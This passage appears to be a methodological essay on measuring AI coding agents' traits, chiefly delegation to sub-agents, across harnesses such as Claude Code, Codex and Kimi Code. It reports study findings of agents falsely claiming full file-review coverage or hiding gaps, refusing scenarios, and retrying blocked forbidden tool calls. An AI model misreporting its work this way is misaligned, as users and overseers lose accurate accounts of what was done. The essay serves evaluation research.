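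Karstadt's issue matters because other models often delegate on the same product. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents file-review tasks and left them free to delegate. On Claude Code, Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs, Fable 5 in 44, and four models from other companies in 45 to 74. The researchers add in a footnote that Opus 5 "appears not to call subagents unless explicitly asked to", but they cite Karstadt's issue and give no count, so the footnote adds little independent support.

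Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, as it stood on 28 October, says that Claude Code "adds a delegation instruction of its own" for Claude Opus 5 when a session uses the product's standard system prompt. Sessions with a different system prompt, or none, do not get the instruction.

We therefore know that Claude Code gives Opus 5 an instruction about delegation. Karstadt's report is the source for the instruction's wording, the version that introduced it and the claim that no other model receives it. The claim that users cannot opt out no longer holds for developers, at least, because they can replace the system prompt.

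The same guide says that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and advises developers to limit this because delegating small tasks wastes time and money. If that is right, an evaluator who compared the three Claude models in Claude Code and attributed the result to disposition could get the order backwards. An instruction like the one reported would explain why Opus 5 delegated less there despite being more inclined to delegate. Because Opus 5 has the tool and can use it when asked, its low rate would be a choice rate rather than a structural zero, measured under an instruction that the other models may not have had.

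Researchers can't settle the matter by using an earlier version, because Opus 5 requires 2.1.219 or later (Anthropic, 2026). Replacing the system prompt would remove the instruction, but also everything else in the prompt, any of which might affect delegation.

Claude Code also gives different models different system prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut more than 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The old prompt instructed the model to write no code comments by default, while the new one instructs it to match the surrounding code. Two models on the same version of Claude Code could therefore differ in how much they comment because they have different instructions. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut, but that result doesn't show how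 much the models' working habits changed.

Since version 2.1.268, Claude Code has provided its task-list tools by default only on older models, up to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. If an evaluator measures planning by counting the task lists made with these tools, newer models on default settings will all score zero because they lack the tools. Claude Code also requires Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models to read an existing file before editing it, but often lets newer models skip this step. An older model may therefore seem more careful than its successor because Claude Code rejects the older model's edits to files it hasn't read.

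Running every model in one product therefore doesn't guarantee that they all get the same platform. Smyth and colleagues say that using Claude Code for the four outside models held the agent software fixed, including its prompting. That may well be true of those four, but the requests Claude Code sent for each model would be better evidence than the product's name.

### Checks before the first run

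An evaluator can see those requests by routing the harness's traffic through a logging proxy, a program that passes each request to the provider and keeps a copy. The evaluator then runs the same short task with each model, compares the copies line by line, and adds any difference apart from the model's name to the inventory. This would show whether Opus 5 receives the reported sentence and whether Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 receive it too.

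The evaluator should capture every request in a few complete runs, including some in which the agent delegates, because the first request doesn't show everything the platform sends to the model. Claude Code has at times inserted reminders every five turns, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*. It also withholds the full definitions of some tools until the model searches for them, and most of its sub-agents have a different system prompt from the main agent.

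Captures go out of date quickly. *Claude Code Tools* (2025) lists the 18 tools that Claude Code had on 9 December 2025. A year later, at least four entries no longer match the default on a Mac running a recent model, because Anthropic has renamed the sub-agent tool from Task to Agent and removed both file-search tools and the task list.

The proxy can change the platform. If it presents a model under a name that Claude Code does not recognise, the model loses the task-list tools by default. Since 6 November, Claude Code's automatic approval has also been stricter in some sessions that reach the model through an intermediate server. The evaluator should use the proxy in every run or compare a few runs with and without it.

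#### Does every tool work for every model?

A tool on the list may still fail. In Claude Code, a fork at the depth limit still has the sub-agent tool in its list, but calling the tool returns an error. The evaluator should therefore explicitly ask each model to use each tool on a small task with a known answer.

Mercer describes a suitable test for sub-agents. The user asks a named sub-agent to count the changed files in a repository, then counts them independently. The test passes if the log contains a call to the sub-agent tool, the sub-agent returns a separate result, and that result is correct, so a model that only says it delegated would fail.

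These test runs show that a tool is available, but not how readily a model would use it unprompted. Opus 5 would pass even under the reported instruction, because the user has asked it to use the tool. The evaluator should leave these runs out of the results.

#### Does the log include the sub-agents' work?

Smyth and colleagues found that the products they tested store sub-agents' activity in different ways. Their software collected these records and added the sub-agents' file reads to the main transcript before measuring anything. Without that step, delegation could have looked like dishonesty. Suppose an agent reads 10 files itself, gives another 30 to sub-agents, and truthfully reports that all 40 were reviewed. An evaluator who saw only the main agent's log would count 10 files and mark the report as false.

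The evaluator can test the collected log for gaps by putting a unique phrase in a file, having a sub-agent read that file, and searching the log for the phrase. If the phrase is missing, the log is incomplete. The evaluator should also copy the transcripts somewhere safe before the product deletes them.

An evaluator can also overcount delegation, for instance by including every web page that Claude Code reads through its built-in sub-agent. In non-interactive use, the evaluator can recognise sessions that use this sub-agent from the start-up record, which, according to Anthropic, lists it among the agents and omits the ordinary web tool from the tool list. The evaluator can then subtract those calls, or can switch the sub-agent off.

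#### Which version ran?

The limits on delegation in Claude Code changed several times in 2026. JessYT's *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents* reported that version 2.1.172, released on 10 June, first let sub-agents start other sub-agents, up to five levels deep. In July, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reported a new limit on how many sub-agents could run at once and a changed default for nesting. Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.219 Major Updates* (2026) reported that the defaults for sub-agents changed again two versions later. By late November the default nesting depth was three. A study from June and another from November would therefore have had different limits on delegation, even with the same model and tasks.

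For an open-source harness, the evaluator can record the exact commit, as Rombaut did, so that anyone can later read the code that ran. Rombaut had to exclude Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source. For such products, the evaluator has to record the version number and the captured requests instead.

Claude Code can change even when its version number stays the same, because it fetches feature flags, which are settings that Anthropic can change from its servers. On 6 November, Anthropic added a variable that stops the fetching and returns every flag to its built-in default. Setting this variable makes runs easier to repeat but can also make automatic approval stricter, so the tested platform may differ from the one most people use.

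The model that a name refers to can also change. On 9 November, "fable" began to refer to Claude Fable 5.2, so an evaluator should record the full model identifier. The evaluator should also record the effort levels of the main agent and its sub-agents, because on 3 November Anthropic changed the effort level for sub-agents that run on a different model from the main agent.

Small platform updates can directly affect a trait. Until 6 November, if the model failed to schedule the next step of a repeating task whose timing it controlled, the platform woke the agent anyway. The task now ends instead, so measured persistence could fall with no change in the model. Before the same update, the main agent was advised to do the work itself when a safeguard stopped one of its sub-agents. It is now told to retry with a narrower request or inform the user. An update during data collection creates a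 second platform, so the evaluator should repeat the checks before adding more runs.

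## Choose between one shared platform and each agent's own

Once the evaluator knows what each platform offers, they decide where to run the models. On a shared platform, every model uses the same harness, tools and standing instructions. The alternative is to run each model on its native platform, the product its developer ships it in.

Moving agents from their own platforms to a shared one can reverse a result. Smyth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, delegated in none of 100 runs in Codex, while Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 in Claude Code. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran both models on a modified version of Kimi Code, a coding product from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GPT-5.6-Sol delegated in 154 of 166 tasks and Sonnet 5 in 77. The two studies also used different tasks and instructions, so the platforms may not account for the whole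 reversal.

### Sub-agents for every model

The clearest evidence that models differ in how readily they delegate comes from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten fictional companies at the end of a month. The agent might have to reconcile two ledgers or post a batch of invoices. On average it has to find and read seven or eight files, which it could easily delegate.

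The team used two harnesses. The Loop Harness is a plain loop with 91 tools for files, spreadsheets, email, code and accounting software. The Ramp Harness, which the team built with the finance company Ramp, has the same 91 tools and 11 more for managing the run, including tools that start sub-agents. A sub-agent receives a goal, works alongside the main agent with read-only tools, and returns its result. No model can delegate in the Loop Harness, so every delegation count there is zero regardless of the model's tendency to delegate. Eight models ran in the Ramp Harness, where all could delegate. GPT-5.6-Sol ran only in the Loop Harness.

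| Model | Runs with sub-agents | Sub-agents per task | Score in Ramp minus score in Loop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | +0.5, +2.4, +7.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | +0.5, −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | +1.3, +0.9 |

Fable 5 also used more sub-agents in the runs where it delegated at all, about 5.5 per run compared with between 1.5 and 3.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. These averages come from dividing the second column of figures by the first.

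Benchek and colleagues conclude that delegation "reads more as a model trait than a mechanism that raises scores". They reason that if models delegated because it helped, the heaviest delegators should have gained most from the Ramp Harness, but Fable 5's and GLM-5.2's scores changed by less than a point. Only Grok 4.5's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it delegated in 69% of its runs.

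That argument is weaker than the data behind it, since a model that wrongly expects to benefit from delegating could get the same score as one that delegates from habit. The score change also reflects more than delegation, because the Ramp Harness blocks repeated tool calls and checks each call's arguments. The study's design is a better reason to attribute the differences in delegation to the models. All eight had the same tasks, tools and opportunity to delegate, yet their delegation rates ranged from 12% to 89%.

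Some settings differed between models. Fable 5 ran at maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high, but Grok 4.5 also ran at high and delegated over five times as often as Gemini. Fable 5 and Gemini both have million-token context windows, so context size doesn't explain why Fable 5 delegated and Gemini rarely did. But effort labels from different companies may not mean the same thing, and nobody has rerun Gemini at a higher setting.

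The Ramp Harness checks arguments before it runs a call, so the count may leave out malformed requests for sub-agents. Gemini and Qwen, the two models at the bottom, probably did not try to delegate, but a tally of their failed requests would show whether they did.

Researchers can also use a shared platform to see when a model delegates. Ding and colleagues' annotators judged that sub-agents would help in 89 of the 166 tasks and that one agent was efficient enough in the other 77. The rates below are calculated from the errors the team reports.

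| Model | Delegated where sub-agents should help | Delegated where one agent was enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92% | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 17% |

GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3 have similar results in the first column, but only GLM-5.3 delegated less when delegation had little benefit. The harness's instructions included norms for delegating and worked examples. GPT-5.6-Sol may have been following those closely, in which case its 94% reflects instruction-following as much as a tendency to delegate.

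### What native products reveal

Smyth and colleagues had a good reason to use native products. They wanted to know whether people can trust what coding agents report about their own work, and people use these models through products. A product's prompting, context management and tools all shape the final report, and an artificial harness would have replaced them.

The OverclaimBench benchmark has five file-review scenarios: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each model ran each scenario 20 times. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line products, and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ran in Claude Code.

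The team counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or a sub-agent. A review was incomplete if any file was untouched, and an incomplete review was misleading if the agent claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. By that lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of the incomplete ones were misleading. The agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of incomplete reviews.

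Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that touched every file missed 32%.

The next table regroups the results by product. The percentages in the fourth column come from the team's counts.

| Product | Model | Incomplete reviews | Misleading, of the incomplete | Runs with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 83% | 61 |
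| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 75% | 44 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 65% | 74 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 67% | 74 |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 85% | 45 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 82% | 53 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-Luna | 78 of 100 | 96% | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-Terra | 82 of 100 | 90% | 0 |
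| Codex | GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 of 100 | 95% | 0 |
| Grok Build | Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 76% | 5 |
| Antigravity | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 85% | 0 |

Comparisons within a product are mostly comparisons between models. GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 45, both in Claude Code, so the difference comes from the models or from the companies serving them. The provider matters here because the DeepSeek runs were split between two, and the model missed 61% of planted defects on one and 42% on the other. Comparisons among the Claude models, or among the GPT models in Codex, work the same way unless the product treats its models differently, as Claude Code does by giving Opus 5 an instruction about delegation.

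Comparing agents in different products measures the model and platform together. Fable 5 in Claude Code misled less often than GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, by 75% to 95%. Someone choosing between the two products can use that result, but it doesn't establish that Fable 5 is the more honest model. The zero delegation rates in Codex also apply to the model and platform together. The GPT models were able to delegate, since all three did so in every run when instructed to in a separate experiment.

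Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved reviewing code, so its 40 runs cover only the proofs and the backlog. This further limits comparisons of its figures to other models' results on those two scenarios.

An agent can mislead about how much it read by claiming full coverage or by leaving a gap unmentioned. The rate of unmentioned gaps closely followed the product. In Claude Code, seven models from four developers left a gap unmentioned in 0 to 15 of 100 runs, compared with 22 to 54 of 100 in the other products. Something in Claude Code may prompt agents to describe how much they read, or the GPT, Grok and Gemini models may all tend to leave it out. The data can't separate these explanations because none of those models ran in Claude Code.

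### Parallel sub-agents in three products

The same problem affects *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 354 programming tasks to GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code, with each product's system for parallel work switched on.

The largest number of sub-agents Codex had open at once averaged between 1.2 and 3.0 across groups of tasks. On the hardest long projects, Kimi Code reached an average peak of 37 and started 67 sub-agents per task. Claude Code started 134 per task but had a lower peak of 25, because it worked in successive waves.

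The products may explain why GPT-5.4 seemed cautious about delegating and Kimi K3 seemed eager, because each model ran in only one product and the products handle delegation differently. Li and colleagues inspected the products and found that the Codex tool starts one sub-agent from one assignment and immediately returns control to the main agent. In Claude Code, the main agent writes a script that schedules several sub-agents. Kimi Code instructs its main agent to explore and divide the task, then launches a batch of sub-agents and makes the main agent wait for them to finish.

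These designs would produce much of the observed behaviour with any competent model. The first sub-agent started 4% of the way through a typical Codex run that used sub-agents, compared with 22% in Claude Code and 26% in Kimi Code. A model that has to submit a whole batch must divide the work first, so an evaluator could mistake its later start for a tendency to plan before delegating. Platform limits also affect behaviour. If the Codex version studied had the default limit of six open threads that OpenAI now documents, no model could have reached a peak of 37 there.

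Results from other platforms are also evidence against reading these figures as traits. Kimi K3 was among the models that delegated less often in Ding and colleagues' study, using sub-agents in 57 of 166 tasks, and the harness there was a modified version of its own product. Opus 5's behaviour changed even more between two modes of the same product. It started no sub-agents in Smyth and colleagues' 100 file reviews in Claude Code, but started over a hundred per task on the hardest projects when Li and colleagues switched on parallel workflows. The tasks were very different, but the difference is so large that neither number describes Opus 5 well apart from its platform.

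### Models trained on particular harnesses

Li and colleagues chose not to swap models between products. They reasoned that training may adapt a model to its own product's tools, so a substitute model would be at a disadvantage. This is a serious objection to shared platforms, and training experiments support it.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports the effect on success rates. The researchers trained an open-weight Qwen model on tasks in a harness called ZeroClaw, then tested it in that harness and in two others it had not trained in. They trained a second copy in all three harnesses.

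| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points in ZeroClaw but only 3.3 and 4.6 points elsewhere. If an evaluator used ZeroClaw as the shared platform to compare the ZeroClaw-trained model with an equally able one trained in Codex, the ZeroClaw-trained model would probably score higher, and the result would partly measure familiarity with the platform.

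*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) extends the point from whether an agent succeeds to which actions it chooses. An agent's model in effect scores each possible next action, and training in a harness shifts those scores towards whatever works best there. The model keeps these preferences when it moves to another harness, even though it contains none of the first harness's code. In one comparison, the harness that at first made a trained model perform worse produced the best agent after equal further training, so anyone who tested only the unchanged model would have rejected that harness.

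A model's familiarity with a platform can also be mistaken for a behavioural trait. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, ran four small open-weight models in five harnesses on 413 programming issues. In one harness, Codex, the instructions told models to edit files with a tool called apply_patch, but the tool was missing from most runs' tool lists. After the harness refused a first request for the tool, OpenAI's gpt-oss requested it again in 91.5% of runs and Qwen3-Coder in 7.7%. OpenAI makes both gpt-oss and Codex, so it seems at least as likely that gpt-oss had learned to expect the tool as that it is stubborn, though Zarzycki did not test whether it had learned this.

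A shared platform holds constant the platform a model runs on, but not the platforms it trained on. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is claiming. If Fable 5 delegates often because Anthropic trained it with sub-agents available, the habit is now part of the model and will carry over to other companies' products. An evaluator who wants to predict its behaviour there should count the habit as one of the model's traits. The comparison is misleading when a model can't express a behaviour because it handles the tools badly. Besides testing the tools before the first run, the evaluator can check for this by comparing how often each model's tool calls fail.

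### Harnesses that hide or create a trait

A simple harness can bias a comparison even though it gives models little advice. It can suppress a behaviour completely, as the Loop Harness does with delegation, or prevent one model from working almost entirely. For example, mini-SWE-agent accepts an action only as a shell command in the model's visible reply, and gpt-oss sometimes wrote its reasoning and left the visible reply empty. It solved 2 of Zarzycki's 413 issues in mini-SWE-agent and 59 in SWE-agent, a related harness with ordinary tool calls. A measurement of gpt-oss's thoroughness or persistence in mini-SWE-agent would mostly reflect this format mismatch.

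Richer harnesses create the opposite problem because they steer the models. Ding and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with different sets of sub-agents. It delegated in 49 of the 166 tasks when the harness offered general sub-agents, such as an explorer and a coder, and in 118 when it offered specialists in areas such as financial markets and academic literature. The model and the tasks were the same, so whether someone described the model as reluctant or eager to delegate would depend on which sub-agents the harness offered.

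Instructions in a shared harness can conflict with those in a task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found such a conflict in AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then gave their explanation for abstaining as the answer. A study of how readily models admit ignorance would have undercounted those admissions.

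No harness avoids all of this, so the evaluator should choose one for the trait in question. The harness has to make the behaviour possible, contain as few instructions as practical about when to show it, and accept every model's way of calling tools. It should also work the same way for every model. Zarzycki gave every model the same generic name, which switched off any part of a harness written for a particular model, but a generic name can also remove features, as it does in Claude Code.

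### How far one harness generalises

Results from a single harness, even a well-chosen one, support claims only about that harness. Zarzycki found that Nemotron beat Qwen3-Coder by 88 to 62 in mini-SWE-agent but lost by 101 to 79 in SWE-agent on the same 411 issues. Both were shared platforms, and an evaluator who used only one would have seen a clear winner and missed the reversal.

Those figures measure success. For delegation, four models appear in both Smyth and colleagues' runs in Claude Code and Ding and colleagues' runs in modified Kimi Code, which allows a rough comparison:

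| Model | Delegation in Claude Code | Delegation in modified Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 71% |

GLM-5.3 delegated often in both Claude Code and Kimi Code, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last for delegation in Claude Code and second in Kimi Code. The studies used different tasks, and Ding and colleagues didn't count planning sub-agents, so the change in order is not evidence about either harness, though it is a reason to run a proper comparison. The results do suggest that "GLM-5.3 delegates readily" is a safer claim than "DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegates less than Sonnet 5".

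Evaluators who have only one shared harness can restrict their claim to that harness. "In the Ramp Harness, on 160 accounting tasks, Fable 5 delegated in 89% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12% to 13%" is accurate and useful. Most earlier work could offer less. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed previous evaluations on nine agent benchmarks and found that only two of the benchmarks had ever had four or more of the models on their list tested in the same harness. To fill the gaps, they did 21,730 runs for their own leaderboard, at a cost of about $40,000. On one of the leaderboard's web benchmarks, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in the other.

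### Running some models on both

An evaluator who wants to keep the realism of native products can add a few runs that test one model in another model's product. In OverclaimBench, a natural addition would be GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code on the same five scenarios. In Codex, it left a gap unmentioned in 22 of 100 runs and never delegated. If it left gaps unmentioned about as rarely as the other models in Claude Code, and delegated in half its runs, Codex would account for much of both results. If neither rate changed, the evidence for a trait of the model would be much stronger.

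Putting one model from each of the other three products into Claude Code would add only 300 runs to the original study's 1,140, provided Gemini would review the code. Claude Code has already run open-weight models from other companies, though proprietary ones would need software to translate their requests.

The connecting runs use Anthropic's platform, so another developer's model might behave oddly only because it is unfamiliar with the tools. Running a Claude model in Codex would test for the same effect in the other direction. A neutral second harness would also work, and it would let the evaluator check whether the models rank in the same order on both shared platforms.

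The design follows from the sentence the evaluator hopes to write at the end:

| Claim | Where to run the models | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model A delegates more than model B in this harness | Both in one shared harness that offers sub-agents | It holds for that harness and those tasks |
| Model A delegates more than model B on most platforms | Both in two or more shared harnesses, on the same tasks | It depends on which harnesses the evaluator picks |
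| Product X's reports mislead users more often than product Y's | Each product at its default settings, on the same tasks | Model and platform stay confounded, and an update can change the rate |
| Model A's behaviour in its own product comes from the model | Model A in its own product and in a shared harness, with at least one other model in both | Unfamiliar tools may change what a model does |
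| The new version of model A delegates more than the old one | Both versions in the same release of one product | The product may instruct the two versions differently |
| Model A almost never delegates | A platform where it can delegate and has no instruction against it | Some other task or instruction may still bring the behaviour out |

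## Switch one platform capability on and off

Moving a model to another platform changes its tools, instructions and limits all at once, so even a clear difference in behaviour doesn't show which of them mattered. An evaluator who wants to know what one capability does can keep the model, the platform and the tasks the same and change only that capability. For delegation, there are four conditions to choose from:

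| Condition | What the evaluator does | What the runs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Takes away the sub-agent tool and every other way to start a sub-agent | How the agent works alone |
| Forbidden | Leaves the tool in place and tells the agent not to use it | Whether the agent obeys and, if it does, how it works alone |
| Available | Leaves the tool in place and says nothing about it | How often the agent chooses to delegate |
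| Required | Leaves the tool in place and tells the agent to use it | Whether the agent can delegate, and how it works when it does |

Only the available condition measures a tendency to delegate, because in the other three the evaluator has already made the choice. But it is a poor way to measure how delegation affects other traits. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, where agents were free to delegate, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 56% of incomplete reviews when they had delegated and 74% when they had not. The agents delegated more in some scenarios than in others, so this gap may reflect the scenarios rather than an effect of delegation. When the researchers chose for them in a later experiment, the same two models made false claims in 66% of incomplete reviews with delegation and 63% without.

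To measure how delegation affects coverage or honesty, the evaluator should compare the required condition with the removed or forbidden one on the same tasks. Comparing the available condition with the removed one measures the effect of offering sub-agents. Suppose an agent delegates in 40% of runs when sub-agents are available, and delegating raises the share of files it reads by 20 percentage points. If the tool has no effect when unused, offering it raises the average by only 8 points. The 20-point effect helps a researcher explain why delegating agents read more, but an operator deciding whether to switch sub-agents on needs the 8-point effect, which accounts for how often the agent delegates.

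### Removing a tool and forbidding it

If an agent never uses a forbidden tool, that is evidence of obedience only if the tool was available to it. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that two versions of GPT-5.6 never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs, although the tool would have worked. In 30 of those runs, the agent learned while an item was still open that using the tool would count towards its target, and it still set the item aside.

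Other models and other rules give worse results. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, found that every model it tested broke at least one constraint in more than half of the instances. Many of those constraints limit the number of calls or specify the content of the answer, so the figure isn't a failure rate for simple bans. It is still a good reason to count violations before assuming that an agent obeyed a ban.

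A tool can affect a model that never calls it, so the two conditions differ even when an agent obeys perfectly. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 questions that needed no tool, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool listed and 63.5% correctly with a related but useless tool listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It correctly answered "anemometer" to one question when it had no tool, but with a weather tool listed it replied that it could only provide weather information.

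The effect varied widely by model, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B lost almost nothing. A short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer raised the four affected models by 28 to 46 points, but it also cut GPT-OSS's use of the tool on questions that needed it from 94.4% to 72.4%. The experiment gave each model one narrow tool and a single question, so a coding agent with twenty tools may not react this way. Still, when an evaluator removes a tool, more may change than the agent's ability to use it.

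Removing a capability also changes the text the model reads. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets an operator restrict which types of sub-agent an agent may start, and the agent's prompt then lists only the permitted types. A ban leaves the descriptions of the other types in the prompt and adds a sentence forbidding their use.

A harness can also leave a tool on the list but refuse the calls, and the refusals affect what the agent does next. *AgentLTL* (2026) tests whether agents follow procedural rules. When the harness blocked forbidden calls and returned a warning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 6 more tool calls per run and Gemma-4-26B-A4B made about 10 more, because the models made further attempts. An evaluator who measured persistence by counting calls would find these agents more persistent when the harness blocked forbidden calls.

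Researchers face a similar choice in how to require a capability. Anthropic's programming interface has a setting that can let the model decide whether to call a tool, require it to call some tool, require a particular one, or prevent any call. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, when a call is required, Anthropic begins the model's reply for it, so the model writes no reasoning before the call, even if asked to. A study of planning would then record less planning in the required condition because of the setting. The same page recommends leaving the choice open and asking for the tool in the user's message, which keeps the reasoning. This is also more practical for a long run, since an agent that had to start a sub-agent at every step would never finish.

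Requiring the capability in one condition and forbidding it in the other gives the cleanest comparison when both are done through instructions, because the tool list stays the same. Removing the capability gives a better baseline for predicting what a model will do on a platform that lacks it. If the budget covers both baselines, the evaluator can compare them to measure the combined effect of the ban and the tool's presence, apart from any use of the tool.

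### Delegation required and forbidden

Smyth and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on OverclaimBench, their set of file-review tasks, using three Claude models in Claude Code and three GPT-5.6 models in Codex. Each model did each of the five scenarios 20 times with delegation required and 20 times with it forbidden, making 1,200 runs in total. The workspaces and task prompts were identical apart from one instruction. They told the agent either to use sub-agents for "substantive portions of the work" and combine the findings itself, or not to use sub-agents and to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself".

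The researchers checked the logs to see whether the agents had followed the instructions. All 600 agents told to delegate started at least one sub-agent that read some of the files, and none of the 600 told not to delegate started any, so every run in the comparison matched its assigned condition.

Delegation made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. All three averages rose for every model. The share of runs that touched every file rose from 47% to 72% for the Claude models and from 39% to 63% for the GPT models. GPT-5.6-Terra's increase, from 25 to 36 runs in 100, was not statistically significant.

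The ban may have had an effect of its own. Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT models never delegated in the earlier runs where they were free to, so a ban could not have stopped them from doing anything. Yet all four completed more reviews under it:

| Model | Complete reviews, free to delegate | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41 of 100 | 53 | 76 |
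| GPT-5.6-Luna | 22 of 100 | 39 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18 of 100 | 25 | 36 |

An instruction to do all of the work yourself could easily also act as a reminder to finish all of it. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, which did delegate when free to, hardly changed under the ban. Sonnet 5 went from 25 complete reviews to 26, and Fable 5 from 47 to 43. For Opus 5 the baseline matters a great deal, because requiring delegation added 22 complete reviews per 100 compared with forbidding it, and 55 compared with leaving the model free to choose. The free-choice runs were a separate batch, so something else may have differed between the conditions. Testing the models with the delegation tool removed and no added instruction would help show which baseline is closer to the effect of delegation.

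### Why incomplete reviews are not comparable

The result on honesty is harder to interpret. Among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rose from 65% to 88% for the Claude models when delegation was required. For the GPT models, it was 95% without delegation and 98% with it. Delegation seems to make the Claude agents less honest.

That doesn't follow, as an example with two invented agents shows. Without delegation, 80 of 100 reviews are incomplete, and 60 of those (75%) mislead the reader. With delegation, 50 of 100 are incomplete, and 45 of those (90%) mislead the reader. The rate among incomplete reviews rises by 15 percentage points, but the number of misleading reports per 100 runs falls from 60 to 45.

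The misleading share can rise to 90% without any agent becoming less honest. Without delegation, there were 60 misleading reports and 20 that admitted the gap. Suppose delegation lets agents finish 30 of those reviews, 15 that would have misled and 15 that would have admitted the gap. That leaves 45 misleading reports and 5 admissions, which gives the 90%. Delegation has changed which reviews are left in the group, so the evaluator is comparing two different sets of runs.

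This error is called conditioning on a post-treatment variable, because the evaluator selects runs by something that the treatment affects. Assigning the conditions at random makes the full sets of runs comparable, but not the selected subsets.

The counts for all runs, which follow from the percentages that Smyth and colleagues report, look quite different from the rates among incomplete reviews:

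| | Complete | Incomplete, gap admitted | Incomplete, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, forbidden (300 runs) | 141 | 56 | 103 |
| Claude models, required (300 runs) | 215 | 10 | 75 |
| GPT models, forbidden (300 runs) | 117 | 10 | 173 |
| GPT models, required (300 runs) | 190 | 2 | 108 |

Across all six models, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 per 600 runs (46% to 30.5%). They fell for every model except Sonnet 5, where they rose from 45 to 48 per 100, a difference well within chance. False claims of full coverage fell for all six models, from 207 to 98 in total. Reports that did not mention the gap rose from 69 to 85.

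The all-runs figures don't prove that delegation leaves honesty unchanged, either. Misleading reports fell largely because there were fewer gaps to report, and admissions fell much more steeply, from 66 to 12. Suppose that requiring delegation never turned a complete review into an incomplete one. Then, of the 159 Claude reviews that were incomplete without delegation, 74 would have become complete and 85 would have stayed incomplete. Only 56 of the 159 reports admitted the gaps, so between 18 and 74 of the reviews that became complete would have had misleading reports without delegation. That leaves between 29 and 85 misleading reports among the 85 reviews that stayed incomplete, or 34% to 100%. With delegation, 75 of those 85 reports were misleading, or 88%. The data are therefore consistent with either a large rise in dishonesty or a modest fall.

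The rate among incomplete reviews is still useful for predicting whether a report discloses a gap, although it doesn't estimate the effect of delegation on the agent. When one of these agents has delegated and its review is incomplete, a reader who knows about the delegation can expect the gap to go undisclosed about 94% of the time, which is a good reason to check the report.

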